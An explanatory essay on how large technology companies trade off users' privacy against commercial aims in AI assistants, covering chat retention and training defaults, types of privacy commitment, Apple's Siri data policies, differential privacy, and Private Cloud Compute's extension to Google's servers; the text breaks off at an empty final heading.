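# How large technology companies weigh privacy against commercial priorities in AI products

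## What a privacy commitment covers, and why AI products strain it

A privacy commitment is a company's public statement about what it will or will not do with users' data. The large companies that sell AI assistants have all made such statements: Apple about Siri, Anthropic about Claude, OpenAI about ChatGPT, Meta about Meta AI, Google about Gemini, Amazon about Alexa and Microsoft about Copilot. These companies also want better models, more users, more revenue and earlier launches, and user data helps with most of these goals.

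Search engines and social networks faced the same conflict long before chatbots, but AI assistants make it sharper, partly because people tell them more. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers and gave the example of HIV. A record may show only that a person has the virus, while a conversation may also show how the person caught it. Conversations are also useful as training data. Language models learn to produce text from examples, and developers who have already collected most of the English-language web have a strong reason to use their own customers' conversations too.

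### The path of a chat message

When someone asks a consumer chatbot about a rash and attaches a photograph, the app sends both to the company's servers along with other data. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the IP address, the browser and device, the time of the request, a general location and the features the person uses. Some of this data is needed to deliver an answer, and the rest helps the company detect stolen accounts and learn which features people use.

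In an ordinary AI service, the server needs the user's message in readable form to run the model on it, so the operator could read it too. On-device processing avoids this by running the model on the user's own phone or computer. Confidential computing avoids it by using server hardware that isolates the data from the operator while processing it. A company that uses neither can run its largest model on whatever hardware is cheapest, and its engineers can look at a failed request to find out what went wrong.

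OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when other firms use its models through the API, the interface for software developers. These logs may contain the prompt, the response and the results of classifiers, programs that label text as, for instance, a possible attempt at fraud. Part of the benefit is safety. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page on the company's most capable systems, explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, so a safeguard that checks one request at a time will miss it.

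The retention period is how long the company keeps a message before deleting it. A long period lets users reopen old chats and gives the company material for future training and for investigating abuse. But hackers can steal the stored messages, and courts can demand them. In May 2025, in a lawsuit brought by the New York Times, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including those users had deleted. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on privacy risks that researchers neglect, that the order affected millions of people who had no part in the case.

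Retention periods vary with the company and with what happens to the chat. The table draws on OpenAI's policy, on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Consumer service | Ordinary saved chat | What the company may keep for longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | De-identified copies for training; content banned for breaking the rules; data under a legal order |
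| Gemini (Google) | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off the Keep Activity setting | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the original |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | De-identified training data, up to 5 years; chats flagged as misuse, up to 2 years, and their safety scores, up to 7; chats the user has rated, 5 years |

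Human review means that employees or contractors read the chat, usually to check quality or safety. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate, harmful or simply poor, and write better ones for the models to learn from, which software cannot easily do. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, but the text may still reveal who wrote it. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta and who identified at least one person from the material. Turning off Keep Activity stops Google from using future chats for this kind of improvement unless the user sends feedback, but reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons.

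Training on user data means using people's conversations or recordings to build or improve a model, not only to respond to them. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that this makes its models more accurate, more capable in general and safer. Training is the hardest step to reverse. If a Claude user withdraws permission, Anthropic excludes their old and new chats from future training, but it does not remove the data from training runs already under way or from models it has already trained.

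Finally, the company may use the message to shape what this person sees later. Personalisation uses earlier chats to make the assistant's answers more relevant, and a user whose assistant already has details of their household, job and allergies has a reason not to switch to a competitor. Ad personalisation uses the same information to tailor advertisements. OpenAI personalises ads for users of ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. The trade publication PPC Land reported an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026.

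The company has to receive and process the message to answer the question about the rash. Anything it does with the message after that serves some other purpose, and the company has its own interest in most of those purposes.

### Opt-in, opt-out and the default

Under opt-in, a company uses a person's data only after they agree, while under opt-out it uses the data until they object. Users have the same two choices either way, but those who never open the settings share their data only under opt-out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* states that sharing data for training is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off by default for business plans. King and colleagues concluded that all six developers in their comparison appear to train on consumer chats by default. For Amazon, whose documents were vague, they relied on a notice in the chat window.

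Few people change a default setting. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which 7% had opted out of training. If only seven in every hundred users ever changed the setting, a company would train on the chats of 93 under opt-out and at most seven under opt-in. The survey was small. Some of the 93 might have agreed to training if asked, but a company that relies on opt-out never finds out how many.

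The switch also covers less than many users would expect. At OpenAI it applies only to new conversations, and if a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Mireshghallah and Li call this deceptive because a small gesture of approval overrides an explicit setting. Engineers learn little from a rating unless they can see what the user rated, but a company could still ask for the conversation when the user gives the rating.

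The separate terms that paying organisations sign usually exclude their data from training unless they opt in. King and colleagues call this a "two-tiered system", in which individuals have to request the exclusion that organisations get automatically.

### Three kinds of commitment

Privacy commitments differ in what a company must do to get out of them. It can change a policy statement by editing the text, but it must renegotiate or breach a contract. It must rebuild the system if the commitment is built into the technical design.

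Policy statements cover the most people and are the easiest to change. OpenAI reserves the right to update its privacy policy "from time to time". Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will clearly tell users if this changes, which commits it to giving notice but not to keeping the practice. Tao and colleagues collected 22 versions of OpenAI's policy from February 2021 to June 2025 and 13 of Anthropic's from February 2023 to May 2025, and found that product releases and regulators' actions were the main causes of edits. In one small edit, the French developer Mistral changed its description of how it filters personal data from "best practices" to "good practices". About three quarters of the sentences in the 2025 policies contained at least one hedging word such as "might", and such vague wording makes a commitment hard to break.

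A published policy still has some force in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can act against a company that does not follow its own policy. A company that wants to do more with data therefore has good reason to change its policy first. Contract law gives consumers little extra help. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. All six providers could change their terms and give users 30 days to accept or leave. Under OpenAI's terms, its privacy policy also "does not form part of these Terms".

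Business customers can get firmer contracts. The best known is zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor responses once it has answered. Anthropic makes exceptions where the law requires storage or where it needs the data to combat misuse. OpenAI grants zero retention only to customers it approves, keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and reserves the right to make particular models ineligible after written notice.

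When Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it required 30 days of data retention on every platform that offered them, in order to detect misuse spread over many requests. This broke no contract, since the existing agreements still covered older models, but customers who wanted the strongest model had to give up zero retention. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. Less than three months after the release, following talks with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic partly relented. As of November, it still keeps data for 30 days by default, but eligible customers can have zero retention temporarily, until a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud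 is ready. These customers won the concession more because they could take large budgets elsewhere than because of the wording of their contracts.

Technical design can make a privacy commitment harder for a company to break. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. The content stays on machines that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine it and send OpenAI the category and severity of a suspected problem, but not the text. To start storing prompts, OpenAI would have to change how the system works as well as break its word, which is all it would have to do under a plain zero-retention contract.

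Privacy protections built into a product's design also have limits. Because the company writes the software, outsiders need a way to check what is running, such as attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software a server runs. A design also protects only the data that passes through it. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest protections of this kind to selected business customers, while an individual asking about a rash relies on a policy statement.

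### Keeping a promise and maximising privacy

Most privacy commitments set a minimum. OpenAI, for example, promises to delete temporary chats within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons, and it keeps that promise even if it deletes them on the thirtieth day. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours. OpenAI may have safety reasons for the longer period, but Google's practice suggests that a very large service can manage with three days. Smaller companies go further. King and colleagues mention Proton, which keeps no logs of what its chatbot's users write. Proton's example shows that such a service is possible, but Proton gives up the training data that large developers want, so its approach may not suit a company competing to build the best model.

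A company can keep every privacy promise it has made without aiming to give users as much privacy as possible. That aim would require asking, for each use of data, whether the product could work without that data.

A small model shows how the two come apart. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A company chooses how much user data to use. More use brings a gain, such as a better model or more advertising revenue, and an ordinary cost in engineering, lost trust and legal exposure. If the company crosses a line that it promised to respect, it also pays a penalty, K, which stands for everything that follows from breaking its word: fines, departing customers, angry staff, its managers' own discomfort. It crosses the line when

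extra gain − extra ordinary cost > K.

If crossing the line brings a gain of 10 and an ordinary cost of 4, the net gain is 6. With K at 8, that is too little for the company to cross. If a competitor then releases a better model, or advertisers offer more, and the gain rises to 15, the net gain becomes 11. The company now crosses, even though K is still 8 and its managers care about privacy as much as they did before.

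The penalty K depends on the kind of commitment. If the company can rewrite its policy with a month's notice, K might fall to 3, and even the original gain of 10 would be enough to make it break the commitment. If it would have to rebuild a system that its customers inspect, K might be 20, and it would keep the commitment even when the gain from breaking it was 15. A company that expects to be tempted later can therefore bind itself now by choosing a commitment that is hard to undo. In practice, K also depends on whether anyone notices a broken promise and acts on it.

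K has no effect on how much data a company uses within the limits of its promise. Suppose the service needs 2 units of data to work and the promise allows 6. Each further unit brings a gain of 3 and an ordinary cost of 1, so the company earns 2 on each and uses all 6. It would stop at 2 only if it counted its users' lost privacy as a loss in its own right, at more than 2 per unit. Even a company with K so high that it would rather close than break its promise would still use all 6.

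## Apple's Siri: how much user data may be used to improve an assistant

Apple calls privacy "a fundamental human right" and markets Siri as the most private digital assistant. Siri has lagged behind its competitors for years, and some former employees and journalists partly blame Apple's privacy rules. Apple has made two major changes to those rules. In 2019 it began asking customers for permission to keep recordings of them, and in September 2026 it began asking for permission to train its largest models on what they say and type.

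### The 2019 recordings affair

Apple used to pay contractors to listen to a small share of Siri recordings and grade the assistant's responses, to find out how often it misheard people. Few customers knew about this. In July 2019 the Guardian published one contractor's account of hearing medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Some of the recordings were made by accident, when a device mistook another sound for the phrase that activates Siri, so the people recorded had not meant to speak to it.

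Apple suspended the grading about a week later and apologised in August. After a software update in October, it kept audio only from users who opted in, and only Apple employees could listen to it.

The new rules required Apple to ask permission to keep audio of requests, but they did not cover transcripts, the text that software produces from speech. More than six years later, under the February 2026 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the company still stored transcripts by default for up to two years. It could use them to fine-tune the models behind Siri, Translate and speech recognition, and its reviewers could read a subset, which it could keep for longer. Apple stored transcripts under a random identifier that changed several times an hour and was not linked to the user's account. It listed no separate setting for transcripts, although users could turn Siri off.

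Customers sued Apple in August 2019 over the accidental recordings. News of a $95 million settlement, in which Apple admitted no wrongdoing, broke in early January 2025. The company responded on 8 January with *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025), in which it said it had never sold Siri data, made it available for advertising or used it to build marketing profiles. It added that if users had opted in, it used their recordings to improve Siri and "solely for that purpose".

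The settlement was about a thousandth of Apple's net profit of roughly $94 billion in its 2024 financial year. Apple had changed its rules within three months of the Guardian's article, more than five years before it agreed to settle, so embarrassment probably influenced the change more than the lawsuit did.

### How much of Siri's weakness privacy explains

In 2023 Wayne Ma of The Information, a technology news site, interviewed more than three dozen former Apple employees about the company's work on AI. According to MacRumors' summary, *Report Details Turmoil Behind Apple's AI Efforts*, they said Siri was "widely derided" inside the company. They also said Apple's strict position on privacy was one reason Siri improved so slowly, because the company wanted more of Siri's functions to run on the phone.

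On-device processing limits an assistant. A phone has much less memory than a server, so the model has to be small. Even in 2026, the smaller of Apple's two on-device language models has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The larger has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Engineers also have less data to examine after a failure if the request never left the phone.

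The best-known episode in Ma's account is the competition between two Siri projects, codenamed Blackbird and Siri X. Blackbird, which the Siri team explored in 2019, was a lightweight assistant rewritten from scratch. It would have let app developers build Siri's functions, and demonstrations of it excited employees. Two senior leaders on the team were pushing Siri X, a much less ambitious project for the assistant's tenth anniversary that moved Siri's existing processing onto the device for privacy reasons. Apple assigned hundreds of Blackbird's staff to Siri X, which ended Blackbird, and had mostly completed Siri X by 2021.

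Rivalry between managers explains Apple's choice of Siri X over Blackbird better than privacy does. Privacy was the argument for Siri X, but it was no reason to prefer Siri X to Blackbird, which would also have run on the phone, partly to protect privacy. If Blackbird had worked as well as its demonstrations suggested, it could have given Apple an assistant that was both better and more private.

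Other complaints in the same account have even less to do with privacy. Siri's leaders did not want to invest in tools for analysing how people used the assistant, so engineers could not find out how many people used it or how often. Apple could have measured both without keeping any recordings. The team also did not use the data it did get, and some former employees called the work of obtaining it "a waste of time and money".

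The designers' vetoes are especially hard to attribute to privacy. Engineers wanted to let users report problems with Siri's answers, but the design team repeatedly rejected the feature because it wanted Siri to appear "all-knowing". The feature would have shown engineers real mistakes that users had chosen to report, and few ways of collecting data seem less intrusive. In 2019 the designers also demanded near-perfect accuracy before Siri could answer questions from the web. Executives dismissed proposals for longer conversations as gimmicky and difficult to control.

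Mark Gurman and Drake Bennett of Bloomberg described similar trouble in the following years. *Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI* (Tsai, 2025) collects extracts and details from their article. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, was unconvinced of AI's importance as far back as 2014. When Apple later hurried to add new features to Siri, it kept the old code for tasks such as setting alarms and wrote new code for requests that draw on personal data. The two halves worked badly together. Weeks before the planned release in spring 2025, Federighi tried the software on his own phone and found that many advertised features did not work.

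Bloomberg reported that Apple chose to offer ChatGPT through Siri despite privacy concerns about OpenAI raised by John Giannandrea, then its head of AI. Giannandrea wanted to offer Google's Gemini instead, but Apple sided with its corporate development team, which negotiates such deals.

A year later Gurman gave privacy more weight. According to Macworld's *Revealed* (2026), he named Apple's restrictions on collecting and using customer information as a major factor in its failure to catch up. This explanation suits Apple, which can present a weakness that comes from protecting customers as a selling point but cannot do the same with quarrels between managers. Apple's own researchers had also played down the need for more data. Their 2024 paper, which Willison quotes in *Apple Foundation Language Models*, reported that the training data contained no private user data and that quality mattered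 much more than quantity. But real requests from users may be exactly the high-quality data that an assistant needs.

Privacy therefore explains part of Siri's weakness, because it meant smaller models and fewer recordings to learn from. Former employees may have grievances that bias their accounts, and nobody can measure how much each cause they describe contributed. Still, most of the decisions in their accounts would have held Siri back even if Apple had kept every recording.

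### Learning from users without collecting their text

Apple Intelligence, the generative AI features Apple introduced in 2024, made the shortage of realistic data more pressing. Apple trained its models partly on synthetic data generated by software. With synthetic emails, for instance, a company can train a model to summarise messages without reading anyone's real emails. But it-daily's *Apple relies on real user data* points out that synthetic text does not always resemble what people write, which can make summaries and notifications inaccurate.

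In April 2025 Apple described a way to find out which synthetic messages are realistic. Apple generates many such messages and sends them to phones as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Each participating phone compares the embeddings with a sample of its owner's real emails and picks the closest match. The phone then sends Apple a signal indicating which message it picked, with random noise added, while the emails stay on the phone. By combining signals from many phones, Apple learns which synthetic messages are most realistic and can produce better training data from them. Heise's *Faulty Apple Intelligence* adds that Apple also uses noisy signals to learn what people ask for when they create Genmoji, emojis that a model draws from a typed description.

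Differential privacy is a mathematical method that adds calibrated random noise to data, so that a company can learn totals but little about any one person. The noise is necessary because even the name of the winning message could reveal something private, for example if that message was about chemotherapy.

A simplified example with a yes-or-no question shows how this works. Suppose Apple wants to know how many of 1,000 phones contain an email about a medical appointment. Each phone reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. If 400 phones contain such an email, the expected number of "yes" reports is

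400 × 3/4 + 600 × 1/4 = 300 + 150 = 450.

Apple sees only the reports, but it knows how much noise the phones add. If no phone contained such an email, it would still expect 250 false reports of "yes". Each phone that does contain one raises the expected count by 0.5, because its chance of reporting "yes" is 3/4 instead of 1/4. Apple can therefore estimate the true number as

(450 − 250) / 0.5 = 400.

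A single report reveals much less, because 150 of the 450 phones that report "yes" contain no such email. Someone who knew that 40% of all phones had one could raise their estimate for a phone that reported "yes" only to 67%. Either report is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other. Differential privacy limits this ratio, and the limit is usually written as e^ε. Here ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A smaller ε would mean more noise and stronger protection.

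The technique makes the estimate less accurate. With 1,000 phones, chance typically moves the final estimate by about 27 in either direction. That hardly matters if 400 of the phones had such an email, but if only four did, the error would be far larger than the number being measured. With a million phones, of which 400,000 had one, the typical error would be about 870, or 0.2% of the true number. The technique therefore suits companies that have very many users and ask about common things. The company also has to limit repeated questions, because if a phone answered the same question many times with fresh noise, its more frequent answer would soon reveal the truth.

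Apple's actual method has phones choose among many messages, but it has similar limits. It can show that emails about rescheduled dinners are common, but it cannot provide the words of a request that Siri misunderstood, the sound of an accent that it mishears, or the correction that the user typed next. The noise also hides rare requests, which assistants often get wrong. The phones can choose only among messages that Apple has generated. If none of them resembles a common kind of email, the phones still pick the closest one.

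People disagree about whether this counts as training on user data. In *Apple details on-device Apple Intelligence training system using user data*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, one participant said that it did and advised others to turn off device analytics. Another called that misleading because the emails never leave the phone. In a summary of its training data, Apple (2026) says that it does not train its foundation models on user interactions, and it lists the aggregate trends separately. It collects these trends only from people who have agreed to share Device Analytics. It seems fair to say that real emails influence the training data, but only through totals.

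Apple was less careful with people who test unfinished software. AppleInsider's *When you report bugs on iOS some content may be used* reported in the same month that anyone who filed a bug report on a beta version of iOS apparently could not opt out of letting Apple use the uploaded material for AI training.

### iOS 27: a reversal, or an old rule for a new use

On 14 September 2026 Apple released iOS 27, which includes Siri AI, a version of the assistant that works much like a chatbot. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes it as far more powerful than the old Siri, but with deeper access to the phone. Siri AI uses that access to answer its owner's questions. Apple asks users separately about using their data for training.

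*iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the screen that appears when someone turns on Siri AI. On it, Apple asks users to "help improve foundation models and Siri" by letting it collect their text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate. Foundation models are the large general models behind all of Apple's generative AI features. Users can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now".

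Apple had repeatedly said that it did not do this. Axios' *What Apple's AI knows about you* reported the promise in December 2024, and Apple repeated it in its training-data summary of January 2026. An undated Apple support page contains the same promise, covering both private personal data and interactions. Apple's post introducing its latest models made the promise twice, once as part of its principles for responsible AI. During the Siri AI beta, MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training* reported that Apple had altered the post's section on responsible AI.

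Amber Neely of the news site AppleInsider called the change a reversal. She argued that Apple had assured customers it didn't need their data and would make Siri AI work well without it (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*). The wording of the old promise supports her, because Apple said it did not train foundation models on user interactions and made no exception for users who agreed.

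Miller stresses instead that Apple collects the same types of data from people who opt in as before, and that only the use is new. Apple has asked permission to use audio since 2019 and now asks it for a further purpose. iMagazine's *iOS 27 pyta ponownie o zgodę na udostępnianie danych* (2026) reports that people who agreed to the old setting get the question again. Apple had good reason to ask them, because in January 2025 it promised to use their recordings only to improve Siri, and models that also summarise emails and edit photographs go well beyond that.

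Apple dropped its promise not to train foundation models on what customers say and type, but kept its promise to ask before using recordings. The first promise was a policy statement, so it was easy to change. The second matters more to customers because, under opt-in, Apple gets no new data from someone who ignores the question. Anthropic chose the opposite default when it began training on consumer chats, using them unless the customer opted out.

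How a company asks for permission still matters a good deal. Few people open a settings menu, but everyone who turns on Siri AI has to answer this question, so Apple may well get more data than "opt-in" suggests. "Not Now" is also an odd label for a refusal, and MacTechNews reports that the design of the request drew criticism. Apple has handled consent badly before. In *Apple Intelligence Privacy Dark Patterns*, the developer Michael Tsai describes a setup screen in an early test version of Apple Intelligence in 2024 that would not let him continue until he agreed to share audio recordings. A bug that came to light in 2022 had turned the sharing of recordings back on for some users.

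People who agree hand over more than their voice. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, updated in October 2026, covers the older setting, which collects the same types of data:

| | What Apple may do if the user opts in |
|---|---|
| Store | Audio, transcripts, Siri's responses, links opened from some searches, device details and approximate location |
| Review | Only Apple employees may listen to audio; "graders" may review other data |
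| Show to reviewers | Related details where relevant, such as the names of contacts or installed apps |
| Keep | Up to two years, or longer for the small subset that someone has reviewed |

Apple does not say that the graders are its own employees, so contractors may still read transcripts, even though they are no longer allowed to listen to recordings. Neely found the term "review personnel" in the iOS 27 privacy policy just as unclear. Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off* explains that a HomePod, its home speaker, uses the setting of the phone its owner used to set it up, so one person's consent may cover what other members of the household say to it.

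Apple keeps the data separate from the user's Apple Account, under the same kind of changing identifier as before, and says it takes steps to remove personal details. Users can withdraw at any time, but according to Apple's *Mac User Guide*, they can delete only history less than six months old, while Apple may keep the data for two years.

In return, Apple gets the exact words of real requests, the sound of real voices, and Siri's answers, none of which its noisy votes could supply. Yet Siri's biggest improvement came before Apple had this data. In side-by-side tests, Apple's own graders preferred the new main server model on 64.7% of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%. Apple said it had built the new models without training on user interactions, which suggests that it could improve Siri considerably while keeping its old promise. But Apple developed the models with Google, which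 trains on its own customers' chats by default, so Apple may have benefited indirectly from the kind of data it had promised not to take from its own users.

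## Apple's cloud: from its own servers to Google's

A customer who taps "Not Now" when Apple asks for training data still sends some requests to a server, because a model small enough to run on a phone cannot answer everything. In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a server system designed so that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, could read these requests. It ran only on computers Apple had built until June 2026, when Apple extended it to machines in Google's data centres.

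### The design of 2024

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's first technical description of the system, explains why cloud providers' ordinary privacy promises are weak. The server has to read a request to answer it, so Apple could not use end-to-end encryption, which keeps iMessage texts unreadable to the company. A provider may promise not to log requests, but a new software version can start logging them by accident without anyone outside noticing. Administrators can log in to a live server during an outage and copy its data, and so can criminals who steal an administrator's password. Apple therefore set five requirements for the system.

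| Requirement | What it demands | How Apple's own servers meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards | It deletes the data after responding, and each restart makes anything left on its disk unreadable |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technology has to keep the promise, not staff discipline | The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and the equipment around it has no decryption keys |
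| No privileged runtime access | Engineers have no way around the protections, even in an emergency | The server has no remote login or debugging tools and releases only pre-approved logs and metrics |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after one person without attacking the whole system | The equipment that distributes requests does not know who sent them |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check that the software in use is the software they inspected | Apple publishes every production version and lists it in a public log |

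The last requirement depends on attestation. From the code of each release, Apple computes a measurement, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. It enters the measurements in a public log, from which it cannot remove an entry without detection. A request then travels as follows:

1. The phone assembles the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. It adds a single-use token to show that the request is valid. Apple signs these tokens without seeing them, so it can recognise a valid one later but cannot tell whose it is.
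2. The phone contacts Apple through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's IP address.
3. A load balancer, a machine that spreads work across servers, offers a small group of servers that are probably free.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate, which Apple issues only after inspecting the hardware, and its attestation, which contains the measurements of all the code on it.
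5. The phone compares those measurements with the public log. If they match no published release, it refuses to use that server.
6. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can open it. One of them decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Encrypting each request for only a small group of servers limits the damage from a break-in. To take an example with invented numbers, if Apple ran 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 20 of them, an attacker who controlled one server could open at most one request in 500 and could not choose whose.

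Attestation shows which software a server is running, but not whether that software is harmless. Apple could still write a version that copies requests, sign it and add it to the log. But it would then have to publish that version within 90 days, and researchers could find the code that does the copying, so Apple would have trouble hiding the broken promise for long.

The phone also has to rely on the hardware that produces the attestation. This hardware is the root of trust, the component on which all the other checks depend. In 2024 Apple used its own server for this, built with its own chips, including the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that protects keys on an iPhone. Apple took high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, fitted each server with a tamper switch and checked it again on arrival, while an outside observer monitored the process. Apple wrote that the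 security model of traditional cloud services "isn't a viable starting point".

Outsiders have tested this original system. In October 2024, the month the first Apple Intelligence features were released, Apple published a security guide, part of the source code and a simulated server that researchers could run on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher named Drinor describes earning $150,000 for one. The flaw was in the software that sets up a server as it starts, and it could have let an attacker who controlled the server's configuration send data about its operation to an outside machine. In the source code Apple had published, one check that could have prevented this was an empty function. Drinor was able to find the flaw because Apple had released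 the tools to look for it.

In the *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), the audit firm EY judged that Apple's controls over preparing and verifying the servers were effective in the year to 30 April 2026. According to the report, some servers stood in shared facilities that Apple did not own, and Apple relied on Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC for physical security.

### Why Apple turned to Google

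By early 2026 Apple badly needed a better assistant. It had advertised a more personal Siri in 2024 and then postponed it. In May 2026 Apple settled a class action for $250 million over AI features that were not ready when the iPhone 16 went on sale, according to The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google’s AI and Nvidia’s chips*.

Apple and Google confirmed their agreement on 12 January 2026 in a two-paragraph joint statement, which Google (2026) posted. Under the multi-year agreement, Apple would base its next foundation models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The companies said Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute". They gave no price or technical details.

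Bloomberg reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, according to extracts in Tsai's *White Label Gemini on Private Cloud Compute* (2025). The model would run on Apple's own servers, so that Google would have no access to Apple's data. The Financial Times described the deal as a cloud-computing contract instead of a licence, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

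In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple had asked Google to look into running Siri in Google's data centres. According to MacRumors' summary of the report, *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026), Apple was using only about 10% of its Private Cloud Compute capacity on average, and some of the servers were still in warehouses. Apple expected demand to jump once the new Siri arrived, but it had designed the servers' chips for consumer devices, and they ran models as large as Gemini poorly. In May The Information reported that Apple had struggled to get Google's largest models running on its own servers at all.

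Apple has not confirmed any of these difficulties, but they are consistent with its next decision to put only its largest model on Google's machines and keep the smaller ones on its own chips.

According to the same March report, Apple barred its AI engineers from Google's cloud for years on privacy grounds, and Federighi, its software chief, repeatedly vetoed proposals to use it. The ban ended after Google changed its security systems in 2023 in ways that satisfied Apple. If the report is accurate, it suggests that Apple's managers took privacy seriously, since they kept the ban for years even though it somewhat hampered its engineers, and lifted it after a technical change, well before the Siri deal. Apple was still willing to use Google for other purposes. heise's *Siri could move to Google Cloud* points out that Apple has kept parts of iCloud in Google's facilities for many years. Stored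 files are easier to protect than requests to a model, because they can stay encrypted the whole time.

### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

Apple announced the extension on 8 June 2026 at its annual developer conference. Amar Subramanya, its vice president of AI, told reporters that four of the five main models in the new generation run on Apple's own chips, either in the device or on a server (9to5Mac, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). The fifth, AFM Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that require the assistant to use other software, and it runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's cloud. Federighi said that Apple uses neither the models that Google offers its own customers nor the systems that deliver them.

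The Google machines rely on confidential computing to keep Google from reading the requests. A cloud provider normally runs many customers' virtual machines, each a simulated computer, on one physical computer, and its host software can look inside them. Three companies' hardware is meant to prevent that here:

- Intel's TDX, a feature of its processors, isolates Apple's virtual machine so that the host software cannot read its memory.
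- NVIDIA's graphics processors, which do most of the model's calculations, have a similar protection, and data travels to them over encrypted paths.
- Google's Titan chip checks that the machine has started with genuine, unaltered software.

In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add that Google and Apple wrote an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

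NVIDIA promises that with its technology nobody, "not even the system's builders", can look at users' data. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* is more cautious, saying that the company does not rely on confidential computing alone against an attacker with privileged access to the host. Such an attacker might use a side channel, working out secrets indirectly, for example from how long a calculation takes. Apple therefore applies its rules on publication and staff access to every layer of software, including those outside the protected virtual machine.

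One of three further safeguards Apple added covers any component that could leak user data if compromised. The component's attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker would have to defeat both to forge it. If each vendor had a hypothetical 1% chance of a fatal flaw and the two chances were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Real chances are less independent because both vendors' parts sit in the same building under the same company's control.

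Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Apple can add entries but cannot secretly remove them, which makes it harder for anyone to add a tampered machine unnoticed. Finally, iPhones accept only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google cannot install its own version.

The list of companies on which users depend has still grown.

| Company | On Apple's own servers | On Google's servers |
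|---|---|---|
| Apple | Designs the hardware; writes and approves the software | Approves the software; keeps the ledger of hardware |
| Google | No part in running them | Owns and houses the machines; makes the Titan chip; helped write the host software |
| Intel | None | Isolates the virtual machine |
| NVIDIA | None | Protects data on the graphics processors |

Users do not have to trust each new vendor completely, because Apple designed the system to withstand the failure of one vendor. But they do have to trust that Apple combined the vendors' parts correctly, and that job is harder than securing a machine Apple designed itself, including the chip.

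Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), called the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". In his view, Apple needed Google's computing power first and then had to find a way to use it without ruining its reputation for privacy. He is probably right about that order, but it does not make the protections weaker. A company less concerned about its reputation might have relied on a contract in which Google promised not to look at users' data.

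Sandhu also asked what would happen if a government ordered Google to hand over data. Google should have no stored requests to produce, since the servers keep none. An order to intercept future requests would be more worrying because Google physically controls the machines, although it cannot change the software without Apple. As of July the companies had not disclosed which of Google's cloud regions they were using, so users could not tell which countries' courts might issue such an order.

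Apple's January statement is still literally true, because Apple Intelligence still runs on Private Cloud Compute. In January, however, that name referred only to servers with Apple's own chips, and customers had little reason to expect that Apple would soon extend it to Google's servers and so change what it had committed to.

### Inspection and notice

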